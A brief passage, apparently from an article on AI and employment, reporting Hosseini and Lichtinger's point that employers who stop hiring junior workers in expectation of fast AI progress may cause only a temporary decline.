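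Employers may also be too pessimistic about jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger point out that if employers stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to improve faster than it does, the decline could be temporary.
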